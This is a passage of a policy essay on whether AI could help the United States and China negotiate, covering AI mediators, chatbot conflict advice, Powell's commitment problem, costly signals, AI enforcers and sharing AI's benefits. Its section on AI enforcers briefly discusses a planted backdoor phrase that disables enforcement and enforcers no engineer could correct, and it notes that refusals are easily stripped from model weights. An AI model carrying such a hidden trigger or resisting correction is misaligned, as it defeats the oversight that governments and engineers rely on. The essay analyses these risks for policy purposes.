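AI can also mediate by drafting a statement that a group might endorse. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. People in Britain wrote their views on a political question, the system drafted a group statement, and it revised the draft after they criticised it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators.

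A tool like this could help American and Chinese officials with definitions they haven't settled, such as what counts as a serious loss of control over an AI. Officials could submit objections in either language and see dozens of drafts in an afternoon. But the participants in Britain gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Two governments may both like a sentence because each reads it differently, which becomes a problem when an accident forces them to apply it.

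### Advice on real conflicts

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an organisation in Spain that advises on peace negotiations, tests the advice chatbots give about real conflicts. In *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) gave six models three situations from Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five IFIT researchers marked each answer out of ten on ten aspects of good mediation practice. They concluded that the models gave dangerous advice without the basic checks a human mediator would make first. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports a second test in August 2026 with the same models and situations.

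| Model | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |

The average score rose from 26.7 to 37.1 out of 100, but no model reached IFIT's pass mark of 50. Gemini fell from first place to fifth. It may really have become worse, but three situations are too few to rank models reliably, and a small change in how a chatbot answers can change its score a lot.

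Much of the failure seems to come from how chatbots behave by default. A mediator who hears about a conflict starts by asking questions, whereas a chatbot usually answers at once. Two weeks after its first report, IFIT found that a few extra sentences of instruction reduced the main weaknesses (*Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses*, 2025). The added sentences told the models to follow basic conflict resolution practices before giving advice. Reviewers marked twelve answers without knowing which model had written them (IFIT, *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*). Their scale ran from −50 to 100, so their marks are not comparable with those in the table.

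IFIT's low scores give a local peacemaker who types a question into a free chatbot good reason for caution, but they matter less to a foreign ministry, which would write its own instructions and employ people who know what to ask. The scores measure whether an answer follows good practice as IFIT defines it, not whether anyone who followed the advice got a better agreement.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, found that AI advice on crises can depend on the model and on who is asking. Its Futures Lab, which has Pentagon funding, asked eight models tens of thousands of questions about deterrence and crises. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios, but Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini escalated in up to 45 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025). The models tended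 to recommend tougher policies to an imaginary American, British or French diplomat and restraint to a Russian or Chinese one.

If Washington and Beijing both consulted such a model, it would advise the Americans to press harder and the Chinese to back down. Beijing could easily detect this by swapping the two countries' names and asking again. Any AI adviser meant for both sides should pass that test before either government relies on it.

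### Simulated peace deals and working negotiators

CSIS has also built a tool, the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, that displays something much like a bargaining range. Users assemble a draft treaty from 20 items on territory, security, the economy and justice. Marks beside each item show whether Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe support it, oppose it or would negotiate. A panel then shows how satisfied each would be with the whole draft and the minimum each would accept. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains that the aim is to keep all four above their minimum.

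The simulator is useful for showing how a concession on one subject might be exchanged for one on another. But the research team worked from published peace proposals, and governments have reason to overstate their demands in public. Even with better software, the simulator can therefore show that no deal exists when one does, as a secure computation can when it is run on exaggerated figures.

The same laboratory asked language models to draft whole agreements. For CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, Benjamin Jensen and Ian Reynolds gave a model the text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. The model identified the issues any expert would, such as territory, security guarantees and monitoring. Its most ambitious draft included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. When the researchers asked for terms that suited Ukraine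 better, it produced a treaty in which Ukraine stayed non-aligned but could later join NATO, two terms that are hard to reconcile. They also found that the drafts had little detail on how anyone would monitor or verify compliance, which would be the hardest part of a deal on AI to write.

Jensen and Reynolds recommend using the method to generate options for experts to check, which seems right. A bad draft does little harm if someone who knows the subject reads it, and an odd one may suggest a trade that nobody had considered. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* later drew on expert surveys as well as a model's answers. Even if the two agreed, both could be wrong about what Kyiv or Moscow would accept.

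In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, a Harvard team (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 13 people who negotiate access for aid in conflict zones. They also had GPT-4 fill in standard planning forms for two real cases, for example by sorting the points the parties agreed on from those they didn't. GPT-4 took seconds, while negotiators can take a week or more. In one case, the team compared GPT-4's forms with forms that practitioners had completed, and the average score on a measure of similarity in meaning was 0.93 out of 1. This is weak evidence that the forms were accurate, because two texts about the same case will usually score highly on such measures even when one gets an important fact wrong.

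The negotiators wanted help with long documents and with thinking of new arguments, and some already used ChatGPT for this. They worried that it would leak confidential information, reflect Western assumptions and make colleagues lazy about their own analysis. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether anyone negotiated better with the tool. Their evidence shows that working negotiators will use AI to prepare. The winning agent in the MIT competition also prepared thoroughly.

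### From chips to states

Players in the chip games know exactly what each chip is worth to them, but governments seldom know how much they value their own interests. Nobody can tell Trump or Xi what a six-month pause in AI training is worth, and ministries within each government would give very different answers. An AI adviser might be most useful here, by asking each ministry which of two packages it would prefer and working out what the government as a whole cares about most. Researchers can't test this with games that give players their values in advance.

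Trades in the games also happen at once, so a player who swaps blue chips for green ones needn't trust anybody, and the commitment problem doesn't arise. Nor can players grow stronger over the nine turns or attack someone who refuses to trade. The missed gains come from caution, ideas of fairness and ignorance of others' values. AI that recovers those gains would address only part of the first cause of failed bargains, private information, and each side would still have a reason to bluff.

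The preference for control probably carries over to governments, and in a stronger form. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans in military decisions, and a leader who insists on that is unlikely to let a Delegate trade away chip controls. Governments will therefore choose something like the Advisor, which raised scores least in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. A diplomat who overrules an AI may also have good reasons that the game leaves out, such as a promise to an ally or the need to work with the same counterpart next year.

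Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise: the AI acts unless its user stops it within a set time. Diplomacy already works in a similar way, since negotiators agree on a text that their governments then approve or reject. Two AI delegates could work out a package on accident reports, testing methods and minerals, which each government could accept or reject only as a whole. This would keep officials from cutting the bold parts of a deal one by one. It would work best where each side cares most about different subjects, as in the landlord and tenant case.

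### A trial with officials

None of these experiments randomly assigned AI help to serving diplomats. Researchers should repeat the chip game with more volunteers before asking busy officials to take part. If the Delegate's true effect is 0.084, a study would need about 190 groups for each form of AI, and a comparison group enlarged in proportion, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it after correcting for three comparisons. That is about 570 people instead of 243, which is affordable. The new study should also assign some groups to play without AI, so that it doesn't rely on players from an earlier study.

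The trial with officials would pair small teams of serving or recently retired American and Chinese diplomats to negotiate an agreement on AI accidents, chip sales and safety tests. Each team would first secretly rank the possible terms, and the researchers would use the rankings to score the result. Some teams would get an AI adviser, others two AI delegates whose package they could only accept or reject, and others extra human analysts. The trial would include the analysts because almost any team does better with more help, and a ministry needs to know whether AI is better than the staff it could hire instead.

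In half of the pairs, the researchers would announce after the signing that one side had become much stronger, and would let it break the agreement for a higher score. Those teams would know the rule from the start. If AI helped teams reach good agreements only in the other half, where nobody could break them, it would be useful for trade talks and accident hotlines but would do little to stop a race.

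## Whether AI could make promises between states binding

Good advice and careful drafting can help two governments reach a deal, but either government may break the deal if it later becomes stronger. AI could prevent this only by changing the conditions that make the promise unreliable, which a small example can illustrate.

### A deal that both sides want and cannot make

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how a shift in power can cause war by itself. In a simplified version of its model, two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. Each side loses 0.1 by going to war, and the winner takes every prize that remains. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year but only a 0.1 chance next year. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the rising state can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

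The rising state would give up all of this year's prize to avoid that war. But next year the declining state could expect only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to concede anything. Peace is then worth 1.0 to the declining state, less than the 1.3 it expects from attacking now, so it attacks. Even the best bargain it could get next year would give it only 0.2, because the rising state could expect 0.8 from fighting. Peace would then be worth 1.2, still less than 1.3.

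A split of 1.4 to 0.6 would leave both states better off than war. Under it, the rising state would hand over all of this year's prize and 0.4 of next year's. But both states know that next year it could keep the whole prize.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Leaving out his allowance for impatience, bargaining must break down if

*M*ᵣ(next year) − *M*ᵣ(now) > *B* − [*M*ᵣ(now) + *M*ₔ(now)]

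where *M*ᵣ and *M*ₔ are what the rising and declining states can expect by fighting and *B* is the value of everything they could divide. The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is the surplus that peace creates. In the example, the rising state's prospects in a war improve by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, while the surplus is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the rising state would have to offer it 0.4 next year, and peace would hold. A slow decline is therefore much less dangerous than a sudden one.

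Neither state in this example is hiding anything, and they agree about today's odds, next year's odds and the losses from war. An AI intermediary that proved these figures to both governments would only confirm the declining state's reason to attack. Better information can even bring such a war closer, because a state that is unsure whether it can live with its rival may hold off attacking until it knows that it can't. Powell thinks uncertainty was important in the 1930s, but he finds it hard to explain Germany's plans to invade Britain in summer 1940 by doubts about whether the British would stand firm.

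A first-strike advantage works in the same way. In the running example, A's chance of winning is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose A's chance is 0.72 if A strikes first and 0.48 if B does, perhaps because a surprise cyberattack would disable the other's data centres. A can expect 0.62 by striking first, so it will accept no less. B can expect 0.42 by striking first, so it will concede at most 0.58, and no division satisfies both. Powell treats this as a shift in power too, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike.

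Powell reports Fearon's finding that states never fight over concessions that strengthen the other side if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, since one side keeps giving way a little at a time. In this model, war requires a sudden, larger shift in the odds. In Powell's own version, where war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the shift that guarantees fighting is at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth. By this reasoning, American sales of chips to China in small batches could go on peacefully for years, unless China got enough chips to suddenly do something new, such as automate its AI research.

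Leaders can also face a commitment problem at home. Suppose a leader benefits from his country's share only while he holds office, and would keep office with probability 0.9 after winning a war and 0.5 after a settlement. If his country has a 0.7 chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 to him. Even a settlement that gave his country the entire prize would be worth only 0.5. No treaty with the other state can fix this, however well an AI enforces it, because he needs a promise from his domestic rivals.

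### What restraint has to cost

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They want it to promise that it would not threaten another state's survival, but they do not expect it to share everything it wins.

That smaller promise would still make war less likely. In the two-year example, the declining state attacks only if war would cost it less than 0.4, because under peace it loses only next year's prize. If it also expected its rival to destroy it, a further loss of 1, it would attack if war would cost it less than 1.4.

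The promise has to be believable, and Patell and Guest examine several kinds of costly signal, meaning an act that shows a state's intentions or changes its incentives because it is expensive. Suppose that dominating China would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would cost either government 20. If the United States spends 5 on a gesture of goodwill, China learns nothing, because even an aggressive government would spend 5 to avoid a war and gain 50 later. Patell and Guest call this a sunk cost and show that it cannot distinguish the two kinds of government. Paying in instalments fails for the same reason.

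A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise works better. If the penalty were 60, even the aggressive government would keep its promise, and China would not need to know which kind of government it faced. If the penalty were 10, the aggressive government would break its promise and still gain a net 40.

The usual penalties for breaking a promise are probably closer to 10 than to 60. Patell and Guest mention a 2025 survey experiment finding that the prospect of public disapproval can make assurances credible. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to gain from it, and other governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

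A penalty must also deter future leaders. A government's intentions can change after an election, or because the same people see new opportunities once they have overwhelming power. This type-shift problem limits the value of appointing officials with a record of restraint, one of the paper's milder proposals.

Escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the promise is kept, could increase the penalty for breaking a promise. Money is a poor choice, because the United States could wait until it had recovered its deposit and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could keep many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The United States would never need to take the deposit back, and the deposit could grow with the American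 economy.

However, a government strong enough to dominate China might also be able to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that it would have to overcome China and the holder of the chips at the same time, since the holder could destroy them as soon as an attack began. That makes an attack harder, but a state with a decisive advantage might still succeed. Patell and Guest concede that the United States would also be very reluctant to give another country such power over it.

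### Removing the option to attack

A state could instead make itself unable to dominate its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could do this by building AI systems that lack the necessary skills or that refuse to use them, whatever the operator wants.

A modest step in this direction would be for developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. American companies write these specifications, but China might not distinguish between a company's promise and the government's. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated human champions at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

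However, training does not reliably make a model follow its specification, and anyone with the model's weights can easily remove its refusals. The American government could presumably get those weights. A sovereignty rule would therefore be a public signal rather than a guarantee, although stricter procedures for changing the rule would make breaking it more conspicuous.

A full guarantee would have to cover much more. China would need proof that no hidden model lacked the rule, which raises the inspection difficulties already described. It would also need to know that a model with the rule could not help build a successor without it, or invent weapons that other people could use. Blocking every invention with a military use would rule out much ordinary science.

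Weapons might be easier to restrict than general-purpose AI. Patell and Guest revive Drexler's 1987 idea of active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Governments already use locks to prevent unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons, but these restrain individual officers, not the state. An active shield has to detect whether an attack has happened, and both sides would have reason to interfere with that. Its owner could fake an attack so that the shield would fire, and an enemy could hide a real one. A missile that disables itself when it enters the rival's airspace only has to detect its own location. That rule is simpler to check, but the United States would have to apply it to most of its arsenal to reassure China.

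The same locks could work in reverse, automatically cutting power to crucial military data centres if they detected an American first strike. The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 had a loosely similar device, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. But a false alarm would be disastrous if the system could not be stopped, and a powerful state could exploit any procedure for stopping it.

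Congress could make a first strike somewhat harder by demanding a say before any such attack, but the wording of the law would matter. A 2014 bill that never passed defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and finish within hours, so it could fall outside that definition.

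### Why a rival's doubt helps

Patell and Guest think that these measures would probably fail if China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. China is unlikely to be that certain, because it may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state.

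Suppose China would lose 100 in that last case and 20 in a preventive war that was sure to avert it. China then attacks if it thinks the chance of that case is above 20 per cent. If China is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States must persuade it that the chance of misuse is below 20 per cent. Now suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it. China then attacks only if it puts the chance of misuse above 80 per cent. It would have even less reason to start a preventive war that might fail.

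The restraint also does not have to last for ever. If China expects to catch up, it only needs protection until then.

But the doubts may shrink as American models improve. If China came to put each of the first two probabilities at 90 per cent, it would attack unless it thought the chance of misuse was below about 25 per cent. Washington would therefore need to give stronger assurances just as its growing power made them harder to believe, which is a reason to start early. However, an early rule about AI-designed weapons could lead Beijing to think the Pentagon expects to have them soon.

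### An AI enforcer

Several of these proposals depend on an enforcer that will impose a penalty no matter who governs in Washington. An AI referee with fixed rules might do this, and it would address the type-shift problem because an election would not change those rules.

In the two-year example, the enforcer would not need to be stronger than the rising state. If the enforcer controlled enough weapons to keep the declining state's chance of winning at 0.5 next year, the declining state could expect to get 0.4 by fighting. The rising state would then do best to offer exactly the 0.4 it had promised. The enforcer would keep the peace by stopping the shift in power, so it might never have to punish anyone.

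An AI enforcer would have to be fairly reliable. If it failed, the declining state would get nothing next year, so that state should accept the deal only if it thinks the enforcer is at least 75 per cent likely to work. The rising state should accept at most a one in six chance that a faulty enforcer turns against it and takes all of next year's prize. A machine could meet these standards, but nobody yet knows how to show that a powerful AI does.

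Reading the enforcer's weights would not be enough, because weights do not reveal how a model will behave. Even if both sides trained the enforcer together, one of them might plant a hidden weakness, such as a phrase that stops it from enforcing the agreement.

An enforcer could also become outdated. One that the two sides built this year might be helpless against the AI that the rising state has next year, so they would have to train successors that inherit its rules. Patell and Guest consider a system that helps to build a new AI only if the new one will carry the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely difficult. It could also be dangerous, because engineers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. If nobody could change the enforcer, they couldn't correct it, and a badly chosen rule would become permanent.

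Special chips might enforce simpler limits, for instance by blocking models with certain abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. A chip that counts or blocks calculations is easier to inspect than an AI with a duty to keep the peace, so chips are the more plausible starting point.

### Delegates that can read each other's code

AI delegates might sometimes keep a promise to each other without an enforcer. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A stable pair of such programs is called a program equilibrium.

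Drexler's scores for two great powers show how it works. In them, each state scores higher by seeking domination, whatever its rival does. Suppose each state lets a program decide, and the program chooses defence if the other state's program is identical and seeks domination otherwise. If both states use this program, both choose defence. If one state secretly changed its program to seek domination, the other program would detect the difference and seek domination too. The cheating state would then face a gamble between victory and defeat, which is worse than mutual defence unless it is almost certain to win.

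The rule works only if each program can read the other and neither state can overrule its own program. A short program can be read this way, but a large language model cannot, because its weights are hard to interpret, as an enforcer's are. A language model could still negotiate the terms, and a short program could then carry them out.

The bigger obstacle is that a government could overrule the program. Like the sealed computer that sells an invention, such a program binds only what it controls, so a government that kept control of its army could ignore an instruction to keep it at home.

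Programs could also make one side's promise depend on what the other side reveals. In the earlier hidden-weapon example, A's true chance of winning is 0.8, B puts it at 0.5, and fighting would leave each side 0.1 worse off. Before A shows any evidence, B's delegate could lock in a rule that gives A a share equal to whatever chance the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 0.8, A gets 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it could expect by fighting, and B keeps 0.2 instead of 0.1. If it supports 0.5, each side still gains 0.1 compared with fighting. A can then reveal its strength without fearing that B will refuse to give it the larger share afterwards. B's generals could still use what they learned to prepare a defence, unless the evidence stayed sealed inside the machine. The delegates would also need the power to transfer the shares.

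### Tools that also make threats

Anything that makes a promise binding can make a threat binding too. In the running example, A can expect 0.5 by fighting and B can expect 0.3. Suppose A built a delegate that would start a war unless A received 0.69. B would do better to accept 0.31 than to fight, so the threat alone would win A nearly all the gains from peace.

B could likewise lock in a demand for 0.49. If both did so before either saw the other's commitment, their demands would add up to 1.18 and they would fight a war that neither wanted. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) examines this danger with two AI agents that first decide which commitments to make and how much to learn about each other's, and then bargain. One agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give way, and otherwise accept no less than half. An agent might also refuse to look at its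 rival's commitments, so that the rival gains nothing by making them early, but if both refuse, their demands may clash.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully believable and that neither side has secrets, so it isolates this problem from the others. It also does not assume that the agents will find an equilibrium, which seems sensible for two governments using a new technology for the first time.

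States could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand on what happens if their demands clash. A reader of the post suggested graduated penalties. If both sides insist on 51 per cent, each destroys a little of the other's share, and both end up with 47 per cent instead of going to war. The penalty must be large enough to discourage excessive demands but small enough that both sides prefer it to fighting. But a side that expects its threats to succeed has little reason to agree to this.

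Patell and Guest also worry that if the United States could bind its future use of AI, other countries might coerce it into binding itself in unreasonable ways. They suggest that researchers focus on tools suited to reasonable promises, such as promises to respect sovereignty. A lock that stops a missile from entering foreign airspace is one such tool because, unlike an AI that can carry out any commitment, it is of little use for making threats.

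### How likely a preventive war is

How much risk states should take with such tools depends on how likely a preventive war is without them. Katzke and Futerman think anyone who wants the United States to race for superintelligence should expect a high risk of war. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, then China has as much reason to stop the race as the United States has to win it.

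*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. It found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If this is right, an American promise not to threaten China's survival would leave out the most likely attack, an American one on Chinese data centres. Washington would also need to promise to respect China's right to catch up, which would be much harder to offer.

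The historical record also suggests caution. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war "exceedingly rare". The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. In the volume from Perry World House and RAND, Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If China believes this, it would not expect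 losing an AI race to threaten its survival, and it would have much less reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues nonetheless think that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already in dispute. A race could turn a crisis there into a war even if neither government decided to attack the other's laboratories.

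China's beliefs may therefore matter more than the technology. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS, where Guest works, expects China to follow American progress closely and to learn much of what American laboratories know. But it also says that doubt about whether today's methods will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. That doubt lowers the risk of war for now. But if it is wrong, China might discover this suddenly, and Powell's condition is easiest to meet when the expected loss of power is sudden.

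A deliberate preventive war over AI looks unlikely while both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons and neither expects to lose that ability. The argument for binding promises is that these conditions could change faster than governments could negotiate such promises.

### Tests of binding promises

Volunteers could play the two-year game for money, with the odds of winning a war changing between rounds. Some rising players could only make a promise, others would leave a deposit that they would lose if they broke their promise, and others would accept a program that paid out automatically. In the example, the rising state gains 0.4 by breaking its word, so a deposit below 0.4 should not reassure a purely self-interested rival. If small deposits prevented attacks anyway, Patell and Guest's milder measures would be more promising than their theory suggests. Researchers could also announce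 that the program sometimes fails, and see whether declining players stop trusting it at about the predicted failure rate of one in four.

To test an AI enforcer, two teams of engineers could train a small model together to apply a fixed set of rules while one team secretly tried to plant a weakness. Independent inspectors with full access to the weights and training records would then search for it. The teams would repeat the exercise through several generations of successor models to see whether the rules stayed intact. If the inspectors missed the planted weakness and it worked more than a quarter of the time, the declining state in the example should reject the enforcer.

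Researchers could study when leaders might attack by putting retired American and Chinese officials through a simulated crisis. They would vary the evidence that the other side's AI was improving itself, and whether the other side's promises were backed by nothing, by chips in escrow or by locks on its weapons. Officials in a game risk nothing, so the number who recommended an attack would mean little. How much each kind of assurance changed that number would be more informative.

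## Whether the stakes can be divided

An enforcer or a deposit of chips can protect a deal only if the stakes can be divided. If the United States and China both want to lead the world in AI, and only one of them can, there may be no way to divide them. Whether AI is indivisible in this way depends on what the two governments want from leading.

### Payments and lotteries

As Fearon argued, when states cannot divide a prize, one can usually take it and compensate the other. Suppose the prize in the running example must go whole to one side. A can expect 0.5 by fighting and B can expect 0.3, so if A took the prize and gave B compensation worth between 0.3 and 0.5, both would do better than in a war. The compensation could be money or a concession on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President William McKinley looked into buying Cuba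 from Spain, but the two countries then went to war over it.

If no payment is acceptable, the two sides could draw lots. A draw that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, 0.1 more than each would get from war. Any draw that gives A a chance between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. They wouldn't need a referee. Each side could pick a random digit from 0 to 9 and publish it under a digital seal. They would then open the seals, add the digits and give A the prize if the last digit of the total was between 0 and 5. A side that refused to open its seal would forfeit.

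Powell accepted that such a draw is better than war, but pointed out that the loser can still fight. The loser gets nothing from the draw, but could expect 0.3 from a war if it is B, or 0.5 if it is A. Powell compared the draw to arbitration, which saves two companies the expense of a court case only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. On this view, the difficulty is again the commitment problem.

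Fearon's own example of the Spanish throne supports Powell. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain, and Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of letting the candidates take turns. But the Prussian candidate had already withdrawn when France demanded a promise that Prussia would never support his candidacy again, and war followed within days.

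Loser's remorse is less of a problem when the prizes are small and frequent. According to Fearon, Mafia families apparently avoided wars among themselves by drawing lots for construction contracts. Suppose A and B draw for ten contracts worth 0.1 each, one at a time, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning each draw. If B loses the first draw, it can still expect 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from the other nine, which is more than the 0.3 it could expect by fighting for all ten. If A loses the first draw, it can expect 0.54 from the rest, against 0.5 from fighting. As long as nobody can take back a finished contract, the same holds at every later draw. A state that lost a draw for supremacy would have no later draws to give it a reason to accept the result.

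### How a prize comes to seem indivisible

Fearon thought that when states fail to find a compromise, the cause is usually domestic politics. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land freely, but nationalism made that much harder for later leaders.

The political scientist Ron Hassner considers holy sites especially prone to conflict because religious and political leaders both value them and nobody can divide them. His page *holy places* cites the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where a failure to settle led to clashes in 2000, and Ayodhya in India, where a dispute between Hindus and Muslims ended in the destruction of a mosque in 1992. According to Powell, Hassner has also argued that a disputed territory comes to look less divisible the longer the dispute lasts.

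Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, puts more weight on how leaders justify their claims. She argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that leaders choose justifications that will help them at the bargaining table, but that some of these lock them into positions they cannot compromise on. In a post about her later book, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she names Taiwan among the territories that appear indivisible. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so linking AI to the island's status could make the chips harder to trade as well.

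The anthropologist Richard Sosis is more hopeful in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*. He argues that people think of sacred land as an abstract idea that may differ greatly from the actual ground, so they can divide the ground and still keep the idea whole. From 1972 successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel removed its settlers in 2005. Sosis also quotes the scholar Monica Toft's objection that a belief people have constructed can be as hard to change as a physical fact.

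AI leadership is more like sacred land than a shrine, because nobody has settled which tests, markets or weapons define it. An American president could share a good deal with China and still claim to lead. But Goddard's argument also applies to AI, since each speech that presents it as a race with one winner makes a later compromise look more like surrender.

### Rank, margin and supremacy

Only one country can be first, but the two governments could bargain over the size of the lead. They could agree to keep the American lead within certain limits. Such an agreement would work like a lottery, because either country might still reach a breakthrough first, but neither would need to rush.

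In Roussel and colleagues' race model, σ measures luck. When σ is 0.2, any lead for A between 0 and 0.17 gives it a chance of winning between 0.5 and 0.7, and in the running example both sides prefer any chance in that range to an unrestrained race. When σ is 0.01, the lead must stay below about 0.0085 for A's chance to stay in that range. Published estimates of the Chinese lag differ by months, so nobody could hold a lead within such narrow limits. A lead is therefore divisible only if small differences in it do not decide the race.

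A decisive strategic advantage is harder to share. The two countries could not take turns, because whichever held it first would have no reason to hand it over. They could agree that neither may have it, or build the necessary AI together so that neither could use it without the other's consent. Under both arrangements, each country gives up the advantage in return for safety from its rival. A government that mainly fears the other's supremacy might accept that. In Drexler's scores, mutual defence is worth nearly as much as domination, so a state that could trust its rival would lose little. But a government that wants supremacy for its own sake would lose what it was competing for.

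### What the two countries could share

| What could be shared | How it divides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Income from AI | To the last dollar | The payer can stop paying |
| Access to models | By age, speed, subject and amount of use | The owner can cut off remote access, but cannot recover a downloaded model |
| Computing power | By number and type of chip | It strengthens the buyer in later talks |
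| Safety research | By topic | Some of it also helps to build stronger models |
| Limits on use | By weapon or size of training run | Compliance is hard to check |

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other countries, suggests many ways an American developer could adjust access to a model, such as offering models one to three generations old, limiting them to a field like healthcare, slowing them down, or keeping the power to withdraw them. But the restrictions that make access safe to give also make it a weak concession to bargain with. Beijing would not give up much for a model that Washington could cut off at any time. Giving Beijing the model's weights would let it keep the model, but it could also use the model against the United States.

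The best things to trade are therefore those that the giver cannot take back and the recipient cannot easily turn into a weapon, such as a new medicine or a method for catching dangerous models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, give the example of the three-point seat belt. A Volvo engineer invented it in 1959, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. Volvo could not have taken the design back later, and its rivals could do little harm to Volvo with it.

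*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which concerns exchanges within a network of national AI safety institutes, warns that information that makes AI safer may also help developers build more capable systems. It sorts information into what the British and American institutes clearly should share, a grey area, and what they would probably not benefit from sharing. The grey area would presumably be much larger between the United States and China.

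Rented computing power is easier to offer a rival than chips sold outright, because the owner can supervise its use and end the arrangement. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November restricted this kind of remote access. Washington could now offer to restore it in stages as a concession, though the rented chips would still help China.

### Proposals for sharing

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits would not divide them between the two leading countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) consider sharing resources such as data and computing power, access to AI systems, and money such as a portion of company profits. They focus mainly on poorer countries, and they warn that the leading states' strategic goals may hinder sharing. Those states may also use sharing to compete. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump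 administration officials have promoted American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence.

Treaty proposals offer benefits to attract members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans for joint laboratories, including a Multinational AGI Consortium, and for an organisation to certify countries that follow safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If the United States and China both joined, other countries would have a strong reason to do the same, but the plan does not explain what would persuade those two.

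Other plans would share control among allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, among other institutions, an American-led project with allies and companies. Allies would pay part of the cost and contribute talent and other resources, but the United States would have to make decisions jointly and share access and benefits. The paper lists both requirements as disadvantages, even though the partners are allies. A joint project with China would require larger concessions from a less trusting partner.

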